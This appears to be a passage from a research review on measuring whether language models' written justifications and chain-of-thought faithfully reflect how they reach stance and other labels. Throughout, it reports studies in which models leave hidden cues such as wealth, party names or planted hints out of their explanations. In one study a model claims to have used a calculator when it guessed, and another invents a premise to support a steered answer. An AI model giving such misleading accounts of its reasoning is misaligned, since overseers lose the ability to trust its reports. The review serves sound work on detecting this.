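The bake-sale question comes from the task that Turpin and colleagues designed to elicit social bias. On 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that this ranking means little, but the omissions are informative. All three models almost always answered the original question with "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. With the men's wealth removed from the question, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had made them more cautious, but they left this out of their explanations. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich, but it never cited wealth as a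 reason.

A stance model could make the first kind of omission too. It might label a post "neutral" because the post mentions a sensitive group, and then generate the justification that the author's position is unclear.

On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. In one question, a young woman collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food in hospital. Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32.

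For the winter post, a researcher might begin with these edits:

| Concept | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Author's apparent party | "#VoteRepublican" | "#VoteDemocrat" |
| Named person | "now Trump wants to cut the money" | "now Biden wants to cut the money" |
| Tone | "What a disgrace" | "What a pity" |

A human reader might also use the party and the person as evidence. If changing either one changes the label, the model hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but the justification should mention it. Changing the tone from angry to sad shouldn't affect the label.

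Changing only one of these concepts is hard. For example, naming Trump as the person cutting the money also hints at the author's party. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) deal with this by telling a language model which concept to change and which related ones to hold fixed. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the SemEval-2016 tweets as if the author were, for example, a teenager or a farmer. One tweet is about a man shouting at the author in the street, and the farmer version adds that she was out in the fields.

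Gat and colleagues used these tweets to estimate how such concepts affect stance classifiers, not to check justifications. GPT-4 labeled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original data. Either the rewriting made the writers' positions less clear or GPT-4 chose "neutral" too often, so anyone who copies the method should check that edited posts still express the same stance.

### Cues that move stance labels

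Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) provide the clearest evidence from political text in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They had four GPT and Llama models label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Every model saw each statement five times, once with no party and once with each of four party names. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" became "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

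Naming the Greens raised the probability of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and naming the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a negative label by 17.2 points. Naming the center-left Social Democrats raised the probability of a positive label by 6.7 points, although their name had no effect on human coders in an earlier experiment.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect language models more than people, but this depends on which statistical model is used. In the statistical model that matches the human study, naming the Greens raised positive labels by 45.6 points for the language models and 22 for the people. The 13.9 figure comes from a more conservative statistical model. In either case, the party name affects the language models' labels, so justifications that discussed only immigration policy would leave out something that mattered. The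 experiment collected labels but not justifications, so it can't show whether this happens.

*Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label positive posts as supporting the target and negative posts as opposing it, even when this was wrong. This would be a serious problem on the SemEval climate target, where sentiment is a poor guide to stance. The models also leaned towards different labels for different targets, such as Trump and Biden.

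The researchers measured how unevenly each model recognized the different labels within posts of the same sentiment. When they told the models that sentiment was a misleading cue, the unevenness increased in four of six comparisons. Worked examples with reasoning helped GPT-3.5 much more than this warning did, reducing the unevenness from 27.1 to 18.1 on SemEval and from 28.7 to 16.3 on VAST, but they made Llama 2 worse on SemEval. A model may therefore still rely on sentiment even if the prompt tells it not to or its justification never mentions sentiment.

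The evidence on post writers' dialect is weaker. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) report that models associate African American English with opposition to Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana, but they describe the dialect effects as small. Like Li and colleagues, they compared groups of different posts, which may also differ in how hard they are to label. Ruling out that difference requires an experiment that edits the same text, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers' does.

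Newer models still rely on surface cues in at least one related task. *BAIT* (2026) tests whether six models can find passages in news articles that might trigger readers' cognitive biases. For the three biases with the most obvious cues, such as a negative fact or a named authority, 60.8% of the passages the models picked were ones no annotator had marked for any bias. All six models flagged a plain report of a death toll as a trigger for negativity bias.

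### Asking the model for the edit

A researcher can ask the model for an edit instead of guessing which ones matter. The prompt might be "Change this post as little as possible so that you would label it 'against'." For the winter post, the model might replace "What a disgrace" with "What a relief". The researcher then gives the model the new post in a fresh session to see whether the label changes.

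Replacing a phrase can reveal effects that deleting it misses. In the earlier example, deleting "What a disgrace" barely affected the classifier, but replacing it with "What a relief" could still reverse the label, because the author would then be welcoming the cuts.

Models are often wrong about which edits would change their answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on tasks that included classifying tweets about finance. Most could produce an edited text, but when given that text, they often didn't give the answer the edit was meant to produce. On grade-school mathematics, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

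Testing the edited text in a new session can change the result considerably. On a task about predicting people's incomes, Llama 3.3 70B edited texts and then classified them. It gave the intended answer for 67% of them in a new session, but for 99% with the earlier conversation still in context. In the second case, it may have been matching its answer to that conversation.

An edit can also change the label without showing what the model relied on. Rewriting the winter post as "Climate change is a hoax" would certainly do this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this problem on data with only a few features, such as the size of a house and its number of bedrooms. They could run the model on every possible combination and find the smallest change that would alter its answer.

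When asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but often by making extreme changes. To get a house price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest possible edit, o3 made tiny changes that worked only about 40% of the time. None of the seven models could reliably find small edits that worked.

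Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more optimistic about larger models. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, all now old, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each doubling in model size raised the share of edits that changed the model's own label by 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models, but their test was harder. Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review will usually reverse the model's label, and nobody can check every possible review to see whether a smaller edit would have done the same.

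Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the reasons for their label before editing the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence that people had marked, which made them look more sensible. But they changed the label less often, so they were a worse guide to the models' own behavior.

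## Changing the written reasoning to see whether the label follows

When a model reasons before it labels a post, a researcher can edit the reasoning while keeping the post the same. If the label changes, the reasoning can influence it. The reasoning may still be unfaithful, because it can influence the label without correctly describing how the model produced it.

For example, the #VoteRepublican hashtag could make a model misread the winter post as a complaint about spending. Reasoning that states this misreading could then lead the model to "against" without mentioning the hashtag. Reasoning can also be accurate without affecting the label. The words "wind farms" may be enough for a model to choose "favor", in which case the label would be the same whether or not the model first wrote "The author defends wind farms."

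Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found both patterns on multiple-choice questions with planted cues. They tracked the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. In two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the reasoning often steered the model towards the cued answer without acknowledging the cue. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the cued answer was probable before the reasoning began and remained probable throughout, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

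A justification written after the label can only describe it, accurately or not, so the edits below apply only to models that reason first.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that later researchers have built on. Suppose a model writes this about the winter post and then answers "favor":

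> The author complains about another winter without snow. They also object to cuts to wind farms, and people who worry about the climate tend to support wind farms. So the author sees climate change as a real concern.

| Edit | Example | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Keep only the first sentence and ask for a label | The label is still "favor", so the model may not have needed the rest |
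| Insert a mistake | Change the second sentence to "They also object to the money spent on wind farms" and let the model continue | The label is still "favor", so the model may be ignoring its own reasoning |
| Paraphrase | Start with "The writer is unhappy that it hasn't snowed again" and let the model continue | The label changes, so it may depend on the wording and not the content |
| Use filler | Replace everything with rows of dots | Labels are more accurate than with no reasoning at all, so the model may be using the extra tokens for computation it doesn't write down |

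None of these signs is conclusive. The missing snow alone may be enough for "favor", or the model may correct the inserted mistake two sentences later. Researchers also have to watch for reasoning that contains the label in its last sentence, because the model can copy it. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by paraphrasing only the opening of the reasoning and letting the model write the rest.

They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. For the first two edits, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed. These are four of the tasks:

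| Task | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, reasoning hardly improved accuracy but strongly influenced the answers, presumably correcting some and making others wrong. The small accuracy gains from reasoning on stance data therefore don't show that the reasoning has no effect on the labels.

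Paraphrasing the written reasoning left accuracy about the same on almost every task, and filler didn't raise accuracy. Hidden computation and coded wording are therefore unlikely to explain the gains in that model, which is now very old.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic, 2024) questions this measure because a model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with it. Lanham and colleagues also note that reasoning produced after a decision can still be faithful, so the result is better read as a measure of how much the reasoning influences the answer.

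### Planting a wrong argument

*RFEval*, published in February 2026, tests reasoning models by planting an argument in their reasoning. Its "stance" is not a stance label but the answer that a piece of text supports, such as option B in a mathematics question, so "position" replaces the term here. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model and record the position of its reasoning, of any explanation that follows, and of its answer.
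2. Insert a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning, and let the model continue as if it had written the argument itself.
3. Check both outputs for consistency. Each part must take the same position as the text before it, or identify the error that justifies a change.
4. Check for causal influence. The position of the reasoning or of the answer must differ from the first run.

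A model passes only if both outputs are consistent and the inserted argument had an influence. The test counts only cases where the inserted argument opposes the model's original reasoning.

For the winter post, the inserted argument could be "The author calls the money for wind farms a disgrace, so they think the climate threat is exaggerated." The model might then respond in one of these ways:

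- **It agrees and answers "against".** It passes, although the label is wrong.
- **It agrees but answers "favor" without explanation.** It fails, because the answer contradicts the reasoning.
- **It objects that the author is angry about the cuts, and answers "favor".** Its output is consistent, but by the published formula it fails on influence, because its reasoning and label are the same as in the first run.

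Most users would want the last response. The benchmark's examples of faithful responses include a self-correction, which fits the formula only if the model's final position differs from the one in its first run. A model can therefore fail on influence either because it ignored the text or because it read the text and rejected it for a good reason.

The benchmark has 7,186 items. OpenAI's o3 wrote the inserted arguments and also judged the positions, agreeing closely with human annotators. Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases overall, with large differences between tasks:

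| Task | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 24.2% | 12.3–38.3% |
| Mathematics | 28.1% | 7.0–47.9% |
| Understanding a medical abstract | 51.7% | 13.7–81.7% |
| Judging whether a table supports a claim | 57.9% | 22.6–89.8% |
| Deciding whether to accept a paper | 58.0% | 3.1–98.5% |
| Logic | 58.3% | 8.6–88.6% |
| Legal decisions | 70.2% | 39.6–91.0% |

The table and paper tasks are probably the closest to stance detection. The 3.1% on papers is from Qwen3-8B, which often left its reasoning empty. The published average seems to include this score, and would be about 69% without it.

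Larger models did not consistently pass more often. The pass rate rose from 42.0% to 73.3% between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% between the 20B and 120B versions of gpt-oss. Training method may matter more. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. *RFEval* suggests the rate fell because the rewards are mainly for correct answers and format, so nothing penalizes a model for contradicting its reasoning.

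Without an inserted argument, Qwen3-32B's labels agreed with the reasoning above them 99% of the time, so someone who checked only for this agreement would have found almost nothing wrong.

The 49.7% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary reasoning is unfaithful. The gpt-oss models mostly failed straight after the inserted argument, changing position without explanation. They may tend not to continue text they would not have written, in which case these failures reveal little about their own reasoning. GPT-5.1, a commercial model, often treated the argument as the user's and criticized it. The rate also depends on how finely the researchers divide the output. Checking consistency at every step lowered Qwen3-32B's pass rate from 73.3% to 47.2%.

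### The self-consistency objection

All these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests therefore measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. A model could produce its labels and justifications by different processes, perhaps even using different parameters, and the two could still agree. On this view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

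Eight existing tests gave very different results on 11 open models. On e-SNLI, the share of explanations from one Llama 2 model that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% on the tests that cut short, corrupt or replace its reasoning, and 100% on the test that paraphrases it. Its answer stayed the same every time, which counts as a failure on the first three tests and a pass on the paraphrasing test.

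The disagreement is weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. Lanham and colleagues designed each edit to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, so a model can reasonably pass one test and fail another. But GPT-2's scores are another example of how much a test's result depends on how easily the model's answers change.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which checks whether the label and the justification depend on the same words in the input:

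1. For each input word j, compute a Shapley value φ_j. This is the average change in the label's probability when word j joins different subsets of the other words.
2. Turn the values into shares, r_j = φ_j / Σ|φ_i|.
3. Repeat this for every token of the justification and average the shares.
4. Compare the label's shares L with the justification's shares J:

CC-SHAP = (L · J) / (|L| |J|)

The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares. It is 1 when the label and the justification depend on the words in the same proportions, and negative when words that make one more likely tend to make the other less likely.

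Here is an invented example that groups the words of the winter post into phrases:

| Phrase | Share for the label | Share for justification 1 | Share for justification 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No snow again this winter" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "cut the money for wind farms" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| "What a disgrace" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first justification scores 0.31 / √(0.66 × 0.46) ≈ 0.56. The second scores 0.99 because it also depends mostly on the wind farms.

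The method doesn't need edited posts, and it works on justifications written after the label. But a high score doesn't mean the justification is accurate. "The author wants the wind farms closed" could depend on the right phrase in the post and still misstate that phrase's role. The score must also partly reflect copying, since a model that writes "no snow" in its justification is likely to depend on those words in the post.

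When models explained their answers afterwards in Parcalabescu and Frank's e-SNLI experiment, their average CC-SHAP scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The explanations may have been unfaithful, but writing a sentence may also depend on different input words than choosing a label does. The researchers concede that CC-SHAP, too, measures self-consistency, though they think it gets closer to the model's workings. The test took about four minutes per example.

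Another way to evaluate such measures is to create cases where the right explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this by editing a model's stored knowledge and reports shortcomings in existing measures. Its results depend on whether the edits changed what the model relied on.

### What editing the reasoning can rule out

The objection is right about whether the reasoning accurately describes the computation, but it goes too far if it also covers whether the reasoning influences the label. When a model writes its reasoning before its label, changing the reasoning and rerunning the model tests the computation, much as deleting a phrase from the post does. If changing a sentence reliably turns "favor" into "against", the model had not fixed its label before it wrote that sentence. If the label stays the same when all the reasoning is removed, the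 model did not need the reasoning to reach it.

The result depends on the type of edit, however. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, using questions the models had answered correctly. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models could mostly answer without it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

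A pass on *RFEval* is therefore limited evidence that a model's own reasoning influenced its label. If a model labels the winter post "against" after reading a planted argument, the argument influenced that label, but the model's own reasoning may not have influenced the original "favor".

### Evidence from internal activity

To find out whether a model has already settled on an answer before it reasons, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Cox and colleagues recorded them at the last token before the reasoning began. They then calculated

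w = average activations before "yes" answers − average activations before "no" answers

and scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in the direction w. This kind of simple predictor is called a probe. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing.

The task closest to stance detection was judging whether a social behavior is acceptable. On that task, the probe's AUC was at least 0.993 for every model, and reasoning changed accuracy by less than three points. On logical deduction, where most of the models needed the reasoning more, AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. If stance labels resemble the social judgments, a small model may often choose its label before it writes any reasons.

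Cox and colleagues also added w to the activations while the models were writing, to steer the models towards the other answer. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model invented the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. But they kept adding w while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed some answers directly and not through an earlier decision. The same method had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

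A probe can also succeed without detecting a decision, because some texts are easy to classify from their words alone. In the winter post, it might only detect that the author likes wind farms. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, controls for this with a predictor that used only the text and had an AUC of 0.631. Probes on the model's activations were not statistically better than this predictor until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and they reached 0.976 at the end. The decision in that study seems to have formed late. A probe at the end would be poor evidence of whether the decision or the reasoning came first, since the activations may by then contain information copied from the written reasoning.

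Larger models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial reasoning in three ways: using a probe, asking the model to answer early, and having another language model read the reasoning so far. They then compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A large difference in these rates suggests that the model keeps writing as if undecided after it has internally reached an answer.

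| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Early answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, graduate science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, general knowledge | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, graduate science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Asking for an early answer is essentially Lanham and colleagues' first edit, and it showed the same pattern as the probe. A test that uses only a model's outputs, not its internal activity, can therefore be quite informative about when the model reaches its answer.

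Internal evidence adds more when the question is whether the written reasoning describes the process the model used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing, which maps how internal features contribute to an output. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model wrote that it had used a calculator on one hard problem, but the trace showed that it had guessed. When the researchers gave the model a wrong solution as the expected one, the trace showed it working backwards from that solution, while the written reasoning justified it. Editing the text could have shown whether those words influenced the answer, but not that the model had guessed.

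Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to automate this comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They trace a few informative words in each sentence of the reasoning, build one graph from the traces and another from the model's representations of the sentences, and treat a large difference between the graphs as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025).

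However, the labels in those datasets are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the method's results may only match what annotators could see. The traces are also approximations, because circuit tracing replaces parts of the model with simpler components.

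## Testing whether a justification helps predict the model's labels

Most people who use a stance classifier cannot inspect its activations, but they can check whether its justifications make its behavior easier to predict, a property called simulatability. An observer, who may be a person or another language model, predicts the classifier's label for a post without the justification and then with it, and the score is the increase in the observer's accuracy.

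The observer has to predict the label the model gave, even if that label is wrong. If a model mislabels the snowless-winter post "against", a good justification leads the observer to predict "against".

### Justifications that give the label away

The usual justification for the winter post has a problem called label leakage. It ends with "so they see climate change as a real concern", and an observer can infer the label "favor" from that clause without looking at the post, even if the rest of the justification is nonsense.

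Most explanations leak, meaning that they give away the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people do this about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% on e-SNLI. They don't consider this a fault in the explanations, since a reason normally points to its conclusion, but it makes a simple comparison of accuracy with and without the explanation misleading.

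They therefore trained a small T5 model as the observer and had it predict each label three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the label right from the explanation alone. For each group of cases, they computed

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

and then averaged the two groups:

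adjusted score = (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 posts:

| | Posts | Post alone | Post and justification | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The raw gain is (80 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.19. The adjusted score weights both groups equally, regardless of size, so it is (0.25 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.10.

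The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, one of Hase and colleagues' models wrote its explanations after seeing its own answers. The observer reached 92.3% accuracy with these explanations and 90.1% with human ones. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points and the human ones scored 14.7.

However, the adjusted score doesn't remove leakage completely. In the invented example, the gain of 0.25 could come entirely from observers reading off the label, yet it counts for half of the score. The non-leaking posts are a better test of the content, but the fall from 0.65 to 0.60 is a single post out of 20. These posts are also unrepresentative. They are the ones where the observer guessed wrong from the justification, so some of their justifications will point to the wrong label. Reporting the two gains separately is more informative.

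### COLA's explanation test

The best-known test of this kind on stance data is the one for COLA, the system of debaters and a judge. Lan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 each SemEval-2016 tweet together with the judge's explanation, and told it that it could use the explanation as a reference:

| Target | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with COLA's explanations | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 8.1 | 61.9 | 62.3 |
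| Climate change | 24.7 | 54.5 | 64.0 |
| Legalization of abortion | 52.0 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| Feminist movement | 59.1 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 74.0 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Donald Trump | 69.0 | 69.4 | 71.2 |

*F_avg on the whole dataset.*

Lan and colleagues took these results as confirmation that COLA produces "clear and logical explanations" and is highly explainable. The explanations did help GPT-3.5, but they could have helped almost entirely by revealing COLA's label.

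One of the two explanations printed in the paper lists some features of a tweet and concludes that they all indicate a stance against Clinton. GPT-3.5 could copy that label. If it did so every time, its scores would equal COLA's, and on atheism they nearly do. On climate change, GPT-3.5 scored 9.5 points below COLA, so it either ignored some explanations or failed to identify which label they supported. On Clinton and feminism, it scored higher than COLA, so it must sometimes have given the right label when COLA's was wrong, which copying alone can't explain.

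The largest gains also started from very low scores. GPT-3.5 scored 8.1 on atheism, so it must have recognized very few of the tweets that take a side, probably because it labeled most of them neutral. Adding almost any statement that the author had an opinion could have raised the score.

The test also doesn't measure simulatability, because it compares GPT-3.5's answers with the dataset's labels rather than COLA's. An explanation that accurately described one of COLA's mistakes would probably lower the score.

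A simple control would replace each explanation with a sentence that gives only COLA's label, for example "Another system labeled this tweet 'against'". If GPT-3.5's scores rose just as much, the reasons in the explanations would have added nothing.

### Predicting labels on changed posts

A better way to deal with leakage is to have the observer predict the model's label for a changed version of the post. The observer sees the original post and its label in both conditions, so a justification that only restates that label adds nothing.

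Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced this test for free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one of their real examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. But it answered "no" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there.

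Observers inferred answers to yes-or-no questions from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 80% of the inferred answers were correct. This percentage was unrelated to how factual and logical people found the explanations. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues also made a model defend the answer it had rejected, and the percentage of correct inferences fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

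Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would have done without the explanations, so 80% could reflect a large gain or none. Hong and Roth (2026) added that baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* On similar questions, explanations raised a weaker observer model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The explanations also helped people, whom the researchers tested on a smaller set.

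Some of that gain may come from explanations making observers more confident, and so more willing to answer. On one type of question, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random. Observers could decline to infer an answer, which presumably counted as an error.

A second experiment is closer to stance detection because it keeps the text and changes the question, much as an analyst might keep a post and change the target. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. They had three small open models answer both questions and gave the observer an explanation of the first answer. The experiment also compares selected evidence with generated explanations:

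| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact matches (points) |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential word or phrase, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Quoting one sentence helped predict the model's labels far more than an explanation written afterwards did. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

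The large gain from reasoning should be treated with some caution, because leakage can return if the two questions are too similar. In one example, the new question is when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's earlier reasoning includes the point that the passage never mentions that office. This practically gives away the new answer. Reasoning from one model also helped the observer predict other models. Llama 3's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two. Much of what the observer learned must therefore have been about the passage and not about Llama.

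### A positive result

The strongest evidence in favor of explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will quit. For six datasets, they turned each record into a short description and paired it with another real record that differed in at most two features. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and needed a different pairing method.

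Five language models acted as observers. Because a good observer has less room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the normalized gain was 0.0955 / 0.275 = 34.7%. The explanations eliminated about a third of the observers' errors. The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, also a small model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of 28.4%.

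The most important control replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. This kept most of the gain:

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Another model's explanation achieved 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own explanation, although the other model had no access to the first one's reasoning. Most of the gain therefore comes from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer. A model's own explanation was still consistently better, and Mayne and colleagues conclude from this that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But this advantage doesn't require introspection. If a model tends to give a lot of weight to how long an employee has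 been in the job, it may do so both when it predicts and when it later explains.

Part of the gain also comes from correcting observers' tendency to predict changes that don't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of explanations, but restating the case for the original answer might be enough to produce it. A stance test should therefore report accuracy separately for labels that changed and labels that didn't.

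The normalized gain also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, its answer was to swerve. On written questions about social bias, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Stance labels depend on reading people's opinions, so these lower figures may be a better guide than the medical ones.

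Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of explanations "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The definition doesn't require that any observer was right beforehand, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

### Behavior that surprises people

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such benefit when they studied unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The observer had to judge whether an edit like this would change the behavior.

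Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B didn't improve the predictions of any of five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because classifying short structured descriptions is very different from open-ended conversation.

The choice of cases probably matters too. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behavior that seemed strange, which common-sense explanations are likely to get wrong. In stance detection, the model chooses from a few labels, as in Mayne and colleagues' setting. But an analyst is most likely to read a justification when a label looks odd, which is closer to Karvonen and colleagues' setting. A test on randomly chosen posts could therefore overstate how much justifications help in practice.

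### Training for predictability

Developers can also train for simulatability if they can measure it. Hase and colleagues tried this in 2020 by rewarding explanations that helped an observer predict the model's label and penalizing ones that gave the label away. In one case, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. However, their more stable training method produced only one statistically significant change in the adjusted score out of four.

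Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and record the model's reasoning and answer.
2. Run the model on the question without the cue.
3. Have an observer read the reasoning from step 1 and predict the answer from step 2.
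4. If the observer is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, until the observer can predict correctly.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

The training aims to make the model report when it follows the professor, not to stop it from doing so. On SNLI questions, the share of influenced answers that the observer could detect rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

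The method did much less for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different object. The observer's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four main datasets this was because the model's answers became more predictable rather than its reasoning more informative. Training on either cues or ordinary changes didn't help with the other. Training on cues also barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. A stance model trained to report that a party hashtag influenced its label might therefore still not mention the influence of an author's dialect.

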